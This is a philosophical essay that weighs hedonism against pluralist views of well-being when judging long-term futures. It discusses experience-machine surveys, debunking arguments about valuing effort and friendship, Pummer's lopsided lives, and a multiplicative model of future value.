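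People do seem to object less to copying when the thing copied is larger. Filling a galaxy with copies of one ecstatic moment sounds like a terrible waste, but filling it with copies of a planet that has its own languages, sciences and love affairs sounds much less bad. Much of the case against a monoculture may therefore come from how little a single moment or a solitary life contains. But some of the objection probably remains even for whole planets. If a planner had already made a billion copies of one Earth, and could add either another copy or a different but equally good Earth, most people would probably choose the different one. That choice shows only that variety can break a tie. MacAskill needs people to accept a somewhat worse Earth because it is different, and it is much less clear how many would.

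## How much would a future without these goods lose?

The easiest future to mass-produce would contain no achievement, friendship or authenticity. A planner who gave up on these goods could fill galaxies with hedonium without having to supply friends, good games or long childhoods. Hedonists think this future would lose nothing of value. Others think it would lose something but disagree about how much. Enough pleasure and beauty might make up for the missing goods, or a future without them might be nearly worthless, however pleasant.

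### A habit left over from scarcity

If pleasure is the only thing that is good for people, it is puzzling that so many care about effort and particular friends. A hedonist can answer that caring about these things used to be useful. For most of history, people who worked hard were more likely to eat, and people who stood by their friends had somebody to nurse them when they fell ill. Parents taught their children to admire hard work and loyalty, and the admiration could outlast the need, just as someone who grew up poor may keep saving string after they can afford to buy it. Crisp made a similar suggestion in *Reasons and the Good* (2006), tracing the high value people place on accomplishment to the unreflective practices of distant ancestors.

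In a reply to a reader of his post on virtual reality, Crisp compares two people whose lives contain the same overall pleasure, only one of whom has a great deal of knowledge. Anyone who thinks the knowledgeable person has the better life must think that something besides pleasure counts. Another reader asked what knowledge could be valuable enough to outweigh a severe migraine, and couldn't think of any. This reader thought that the value of knowledge would make no practical difference if pleasure and pain always outweighed it.

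If achievement and friendship could only break ties between equally pleasant lives, a planner would still choose hedonium.

### Would people leave the machine?

Nozick assumed that people would refuse to enter his experience machine, and in most surveys they do. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the original question to 79 students. 84% chose reality, but they may have done so because it was familiar.

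In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe de Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along and could now unplug. Each version of the question went to 24 students. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, and 50% did so when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Only 13% chose reality when it meant a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13%, which makes the students' preference for the machine look much stronger than it was.

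De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. If people are reluctant both to enter the machine and to leave it, their reluctance to enter is weak evidence that they value reality. He restates this view in a chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking students to advise a stranger called Boris. Boris has already spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences, and must now choose one life or the other for good. About 55% recommended the machine, compared with 16% who would enter it in Nozick's version. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points of this roughly 40-point rise to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising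 the status quo. On these figures, status quo bias explains some of the change, but less than a third.

Stevenson (2018) reports in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists conclude from such results that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism. But Boris's machine offers far more enjoyment than his real life. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that someone can recommend it while believing that reality is also good for Boris, only less important than so much pleasure. De Brigard's figures fit this explanation, because people turned down Monaco less often than prison, which they would not have done if they cared only about staying where they were.

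Rowland therefore told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of these, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or assumed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. This probably made little difference, since people who thought so should have split about evenly between the two lives, and only one of the 73 said in their explanation that the choice didn't matter.

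The encyclopedia also raises the more serious "freebie problem". When both lives are equally pleasant, a person who chooses reality gives up no pleasure, so even someone who is almost certain that hedonism is true has a reason to choose reality in case hedonism is false. Rowland's survey therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

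### Staying for other people

People seem to resist the machine partly because it would cut them off from the real world. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences but leaves them in the real world. According to the encyclopedia, 29% accepted the machine and 53% the pill. A pill is also less frightening than a tank and electrodes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contact with reality. Nearly half still refused the pill, perhaps because they wanted their feelings to suit what was happening to them.

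Weijers's 2018 experiments looked at relationships more directly. He asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for them to enter a machine permanently, and 42% said yes. He gave another 101 a scenario in which all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could never be contacted again. Inside, participants would meet only improved imitations of them. Of this group, 68% said they should enter.

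Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of people who would stay fell from 58% to 32%. This doesn't follow, since the percentages measure how many people would stay, not how much each of them values reality. But the result suggests that many people who choose reality do so partly for the sake of particular people.

This also casts doubt on de Brigard's explanation. A student who unplugged would lose everyone they knew, even if those people had never been real. The philosopher Basil Smith raised this problem in 2011, and Weijers agrees that it may make the bias look larger than it is, although he thinks some bias would remain. If Cohen is right that people can have good reason to keep what they already value, part of what de Brigard counts as irrational may be ordinary loyalty.

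### Overrating what takes work

Psychologists have found a clearer bias involving effort. In 2004, Justin Kruger and colleagues showed people a poem, telling some that it had taken the poet four hours and others 18. The second group rated it more highly. Kruger's team called this the effort heuristic, a rule of thumb for judging how good something is by the work that went into it. A later replication of two of their experiments had mixed results.

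In 2012, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely described a related bias they named the IKEA effect. People who had assembled a plain storage box offered an average of 78 cents for it, while people who had only inspected a finished one offered 48 cents, even though the boxes people built themselves were no better. Other researchers have since found the same effect.

Both biases concern how people judge a product. The poem has the same words however long it took, so anyone who thinks the extra hours improved it is mistaken. Bradford, by contrast, holds that a difficult process can be valuable even when the product is no better, as with the novelists Smith and Jones. Someone could overrate the poem and still be right that the poet achieved more by struggling with it for 18 hours. Still, the experiments give a reason for caution about such judgments, because people who admire an effort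 may find it hard to separate its value from the value of the result.

### What a debunking argument needs

The claim that scarcity taught people to value effort is the start of a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. The explanation alone is not enough, since every belief has a cause. A child may believe that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal because a teacher said so, and teachers are usually right about such things. If the child had drawn the name from a hat, the belief would be unjustified, because the child could just as easily have drawn Madrid. A debunker has to show that the belief came from a similarly unreliable source and that the person has no other good reason to hold it.

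The scarcity story partly does this. Parents who needed help with the harvest would have praised hard work whether or not it was valuable for its own sake. If admiration for hard work came only from them, it would be poor evidence that hard work has such value.

But people's judgments about achievement are more selective than this explanation predicts. If people had merely inherited a habit of praising hard work, they should admire Tasioulas's Joe, who counts blades of grass for twelve hours a day, and think more of a researcher who refuses all funding and so takes longer to cure cancer. Most people are unimpressed by both. Similarly, if people valued their friends only as a scarce source of help, an equally helpful duplicate should satisfy them, yet Grau expects most people to find replacing a friend with one disturbing. A hedonist could answer that evolution gave people blunt emotions that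 don't depend on whether a duplicate would be just as useful. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence.

Hedonists also have to keep the argument from undermining the value of pleasure. Animals that enjoyed eating and disliked injury had more offspring, so evolution explains the value people place on pleasure at least as well as the value they place on friends. A hedonist can reply that people do not need to trust an inherited belief, because they can tell that pleasure is good by feeling it. This is plausible, but it shows only that pleasure is good, since no one could learn from a feeling that nothing else is.

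Matthew Silverstein, another defender of hedonism, argued in 2000 that even our preference for reality comes from a desire for pleasure, which shapes all our other desires. According to the encyclopedia, people who turn down the machine seem to be a counterexample. Even if Silverstein were right, he would have explained only how people come to want friends, not whether friendship is good for them in itself.

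Nozick's side faces a similar gap between what people want and what is good. Many people want to be rich, but there is nothing wrong with someone who doesn't. According to the encyclopedia, the most convincing version of Nozick's argument is therefore that the value of reality best explains why so many people care about it. The surveys weaken this argument by suggesting other explanations, such as fear of the machine and loyalty to friends, but they do not show that the people who care about reality are mistaken.

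### Can pleasure make up for the rest?

Someone can accept that a future without achievement or friendship would lose something and still think it could be wonderful. Hammerton reports that Bostrom defends a hope of this kind for a solved world, where lives might lack meaning but could be full of immense pleasure and intense experiences of beauty. People with better minds could also think, feel and appreciate art more fully than anyone can now. The compensation Bostrom describes also includes challenges that an AI would design for people, so it is much richer than hedonium.

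As Hammerton complains, Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh these gains against the loss. Rowland describes one way to do this, which he calls "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism". On this view, living in reality is good for people, but a life of great pleasure in a machine is still better for them than a far less pleasant life outside it. Rowland offers the view to explain what many people think, and it explains well why someone would want to escape a miserable life.

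Suppose a planner applies this view by adding up points. The planner would prefer a life with 101 points of pleasure and nothing else to a life with 50 points of pleasure and 50 points of friendship and achievement. If pleasure has no upper limit, some amount of it will always outweigh everything else. Anyone who thinks hedonium would be a terrible outcome needs some limit on how far pleasure can compensate for the loss of other goods.

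### Lopsided lives

*Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017) is about the difficulty of setting such a limit. A lopsided life scores very high on some goods and very low on others. Pummer mainly discusses the reverse of hedonium, a life full of knowledge, friendship and rationality but with no pleasure and a great deal of pain. He finds it plausible that there is a limit to how good such a life can be, however much knowledge and friendship it contains. Hedonists can easily explain this, because they think those goods don't in themselves make a life better, but pluralists have to find another explanation.

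They might say that the limit applies only to lives with a certain amount of pain. But suppose one joyless life has exactly that amount and another has a single drop less. If the same enormous quantity of friendship and knowledge is added to both, the life just under the threshold can become a million times better than the other. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity and finds it very hard to believe. Calling the threshold vague may not help. On some theories of vagueness, an exact threshold still exists even if nobody can know where it is, so a single drop of pain would still make the enormous difference.

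Pluralists could instead say that friendship and knowledge add less and less value as they accumulate. In Pummer's example, painless lives each contain 100 units of pleasure, and the other goods can contribute at most 1,000 points. Raising those goods from 5 units to 200 adds 699 points, but raising them from 500 units to 20 million adds less than a hundredth of a point. Pummer objects that this view gives almost no weight to a huge difference in these goods. He suspects such problems will push philosophers back towards simple theories, probably hedonism.

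A pluralist who wants to limit the value of a life that contains only pleasure faces the same choice. A sharp threshold would make a trace of friendship enormously important, while a gradual limit would mean that, beyond some point, vast amounts of extra pleasure hardly mattered. Pummer suspects that arguments for other simple theories will not be as strong as his argument for hedonism. Even if some of them succeeded, he thinks hedonism might still be the most plausible simple theory, because pleasure is more widely accepted as good than anything else is. But people can accept that pleasure is good without accepting that unlimited pleasure could replace everything else.

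A gradual limit seems easier to accept, at least for lives of ordinary length. Someone who already has as many friends as they can care about would gain little from 40,000 times as many. The limit is less attractive for very long lives. If a woman lives richly for ten thousand years, it is odd to say that her last thousand years of friendship hardly count because she has already had so much. A pluralist could avoid this by limiting what each good contributes in a single year. But then a life of nothing but pleasure could keep adding value every year, and the life of McTaggart's oyster-like creature would eventually contain more value than anyone else's.

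Even a strict limit on the value of a life of pure pleasure might not stop the planner from choosing such lives over rich ones. Suppose a life of pure pleasure can never be worth more than 100, while a rich life is worth 1,000 but takes twenty times the resources. On the total view, the planner would create twenty lives of pleasure, worth 2,000 together, instead of one rich life. Protecting the missing goods would require a limit on how the values of many lives add up, or a different way of combining the goods.

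### Multiplying instead of adding

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, suggests that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a very low score on any one makes the total very low. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for three futures on three of the goods at issue here.

| Future | Pleasure | Achievement | Friendship | Average | Product |
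|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| Almost friendless | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Mostly pleasure | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The first two futures have the same average score, but if we multiply the scores instead, the balanced one is worth more than three times as much. On this model, the almost friendless future loses nine-tenths of its possible value, even with perfect scores for pleasure and achievement.

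Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an example with six factors, five of which score between 0.87 and 0.99 while the sixth scores 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. They then imagine five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average score is still about a half, but the expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others has a product of 0.034, while one that beats 999 in every 1,000 has a product of 0.48. The first therefore has only about 7% of the value of the second.

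This model avoids Pummer's hypersensitivity because no factor can exceed 1. Raising friendship from 0 to 0.01 adds at most 0.01 to the overall value. If pleasure had no upper limit, however, the same change could add any amount of value. The model therefore also depends on capping each good's contribution.

### When does multiplying make sense?

Multiplying would be justified if each good mattered more when the others were present. This seems true of some of the goods. For example, an hour Iris spends with Martin does more for their friendship if she has tastes and projects of her own. Similarly, Ridge and Tasioulas think overcoming difficulty has little value unless the activity is also fun, beautiful or worthwhile in some other way.

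Moorhouse and MacAskill offer an analogy with individual wellbeing. A person may have good friends, a comfortable home and work they enjoy, but suffer from chronic pain. That one problem alone may make their life closer to an average life than to the best ones.

Addition can also explain this example if severe pain subtracts a great deal, so the example doesn't show which rule is right. The two rules give different results for people who have several problems. Suppose a cure raises a patient's health score from 0.1 to 1. If she scores 1 for both friendship and work, the product of her scores rises by 0.9. If she scores 0.1 for each, it rises by only 0.009, so curing a lonely patient with a miserable job would do a hundredth as much good. Almost any doctor would reject that conclusion. Multiplication may describe how some goods combine, but relief from pain seems valuable whatever else a person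 has.

The size of the loss also depends on how a theorist divides up the factors. If a future scores 0.5 for personal relationships, that factor halves its value. If the theorist instead counts friendship and romantic love separately and gives each 0.5, the two factors cut the future's value to a quarter, although nobody's relationships have changed. A defender of the model needs a reason to prefer one way of counting.

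It is also questionable to draw the five factors independently, as if success on one made success on another no more likely. A society that thinks carefully about friendship will probably think carefully about autonomy too. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, more than five times as high.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, points out that scores between 0 and 1 cannot represent a future that is worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering animals across the universe. Allowing negative scores would not help, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. A commenter on Forethought's summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, adds that if value is so fragile, fixing one factor will usually leave a future that still fails on many others. MacAskill replies that this is true if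 there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five.

The model also doesn't specify which factors belong in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which are blissful but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If autonomy and growth are good in themselves, that future might lose almost everything of value. But if only experience counts, a future full of friendship and striving might be a great waste, because the same resources could have made more happiness machines. A pluralist can use the model to estimate how much a missing good might matter, but a hedonist would leave that good out of the calculation.

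Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and use gambles to measure everything between. On this scale, a pluralist who gives the almost friendless future a score of 0.1 must think that a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of extinction is better than the almost friendless future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that intuition strongly favours a guaranteed good future over such gambles, but argue that intuition is mistaken. One of their main reasons is that the best future might be billions of times larger, which doesn't apply to two futures of the same size that differ only in how much friendship they contain. Someone who would refuse this gamble even for a future of the same size with far better friendships must think that the almost friendless future keeps at least a fifth of the best future's value.
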